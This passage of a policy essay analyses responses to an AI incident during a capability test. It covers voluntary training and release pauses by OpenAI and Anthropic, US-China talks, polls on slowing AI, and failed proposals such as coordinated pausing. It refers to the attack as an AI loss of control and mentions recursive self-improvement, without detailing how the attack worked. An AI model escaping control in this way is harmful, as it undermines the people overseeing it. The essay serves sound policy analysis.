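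The same week, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips and on Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad. These controls are legally binding, unlike anything the two presidents said about safety. They seem to respond more to rivalry with China than to the attack, and Bessent defended America's lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks, and a treaty would be hard to imagine without such talks.

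### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei says no security incident prompted this, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. These measures and OpenAI's cover quite different activities:

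| Measure | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Training, evaluation and much internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Service to customers, apparently |
| OpenAI's cancelled release | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given | Work on other models |
| Anthropic's pause on releases | General release of new frontier models | Until the company is better at detecting misuse | Development, and use inside the company |
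| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Smaller research and work on existing models |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days for each model | Safety research, and capability research with older models |

All of these measures are voluntary. Only OpenAI's September pause stopped frontier training already under way, and it was the shortest of the measures that affected training. Anthropic has continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most powerful models, according to Scripps News, so a customer might not have noticed that the company was holding back.

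Anthropic's most lasting change may be its reassignment of staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Many of them came from the teams that build its models, so the change could slow capability research for much longer than six weeks, although the company could move them back.

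Besides the attack, pressure from Anthropic's former supporters probably contributed to these changes. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut in November to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

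### Who objected, and who carried on

Trump's tone has softened a little. At the Shenzhen summit he called superintelligence "almost completely good" but said "We have to be careful". He also told Fox News that both he and Xi want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and he hasn't proposed a binding limit on it.

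Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, so he was objecting only to a common slowdown. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in November, when he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to leave their "default path".

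Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The releases show why a company might hesitate to stop again, though it isn't clear that Google gained much from its rivals' restraint, because it would have planned these models long before. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors, and it wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind.

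Others think the careful companies also want an advantage. Critics accused the letter's signers of seeking rules that would protect them from competition, and asked why they wanted the US government to stop work they could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief said these criticisms had merit. Some people had already called Anthropic's June proposal a cover for its coming stock market listing.

People who suspected that the warnings were marketing could cite the rise in Anthropic's shares, which gained 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to WPXI. But a company can also profit from a warning that is true. If investors reward restraint, a company loses less by holding back than game-theory models of races assume. Investors may instead have been responding to Anthropic's announcement that day that its unreleased models had helped find a new method of attacking a type of encryption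 designed to resist quantum computers. The method poses no practical threat, but it was impressive work. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain as marketing, because it cancelled a release and put off its listing.

### Opinion polls before and after the summer

To open a policy window, the attack would have to make more people want a slowdown, or make those who already wanted one care more. There is little sign that more people want one. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov told American adults about that year's open letter and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Three months later, it asked voters on behalf of the AI Policy Institute whether they would rather slow AI development down or speed it up. The Future of Life Institute asked about superhuman AI in 2025. Two polls from September 2026 show opinion after the attack. CBS News' *Will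 AI harm humans?* (2026) describes one, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes the other, which was by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023, more than 20,000 US adults | A six-month pause on some AI development | 69% in favour |
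| AI Policy Institute | July 2023, about 1,000 US voters | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% for slowing, 8% for speeding up |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe, or for never doing it |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 US adults | Whether AI should slow down or stop | Most for slowing, very few for stopping completely |
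| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026, US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

These questions are too different to measure a change of a few percentage points. People who call AI's progress "too fast" don't necessarily support any policy, and YouGov's first question mentioned that experts supported the pause, which may have raised the figure. But if the attack had turned a reluctant public into one that wanted a slowdown, the earlier figures should be much lower than the later ones, and they aren't. About two-thirds of Americans seem to have favored slowing down since 2023, when almost nothing had gone wrong.

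The September polls give campaigners for a full pause less support than the headline figures suggest. Most people in the CBS News poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. A public that wants both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China might support a joint slowdown, but would probably turn against one that China ignored. But in the AP-NORC poll, about 80% of people said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said that about competing with China.

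Concern also crosses party lines. Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast. Neither party has gained much from this, since 23% of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Politicians might see this as an opportunity, or conclude that few people will vote on the issue. The attack may have made people feel more strongly about AI, which the polls don't measure. PauseAI got far more volunteers after the attack, but the London march in November was still small.

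### Which proposals got anywhere

Governments and companies mostly took up proposals that reveal danger without requiring anyone to slow down, such as outside evaluators, audits and a warning channel. This fits Kingdon's observation that politicians reach for what is already available, but governments and companies also chose proposals that demanded little of them. The only measures that held AI back were ones companies imposed on themselves. Several of these restricted releases, much as Hall had suggested in June, so they did less to reduce the risk from models that companies use internally.

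The clearest failure was coordinated pausing. Alaga and Schuett had proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, all the other developers would halt related work. The Hugging Face attack happened during such a test, and every leading company knew about it within weeks. Each company then decided for itself whether and when to hold back. None had signed up to the scheme beforehand, and antitrust law made it risky to start afterwards. No government adopted a compute cap, a treaty or an exclusive project.

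Congress has hardly had time to act. It was in recess before the November elections, and major laws usually take longer than five months even after a disaster. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog notes that Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting about 8 months after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Dodd-Frank Act on banking took nearly two years after Lehman Brothers failed, not the 15 months the commenter gives. Agencies then have to write detailed rules, and the commenter expects four to six years in all before officials could enforce them. If the most dangerous stage of AI development comes sooner than that, only a law that works without new rules, or one drafted in advance, would take effect in time.

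Some lawmakers now want to move faster. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027". She was responding to Wang's essay rather than the attack, which suggests that statements from people in the industry can matter as much as incidents.

The attack was also a weak test because it injured no one. Thalidomide and the Cuban missile crisis led to quick agreements after people had seen terrible harm or come very close to it. An AI incident that killed people might do the same, but by then the systems involved could be harder to contain. It might also lead a frightened government to take over AI development instead of stopping it. We can't tell from the attack which is more likely, or what would have happened without it, since AI was speeding up at the same time and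 Anthropic was already talking about a pause. But five months later no government had halted frontier training, which is evidence against the hope that a visible loss of control will by itself make one do so.
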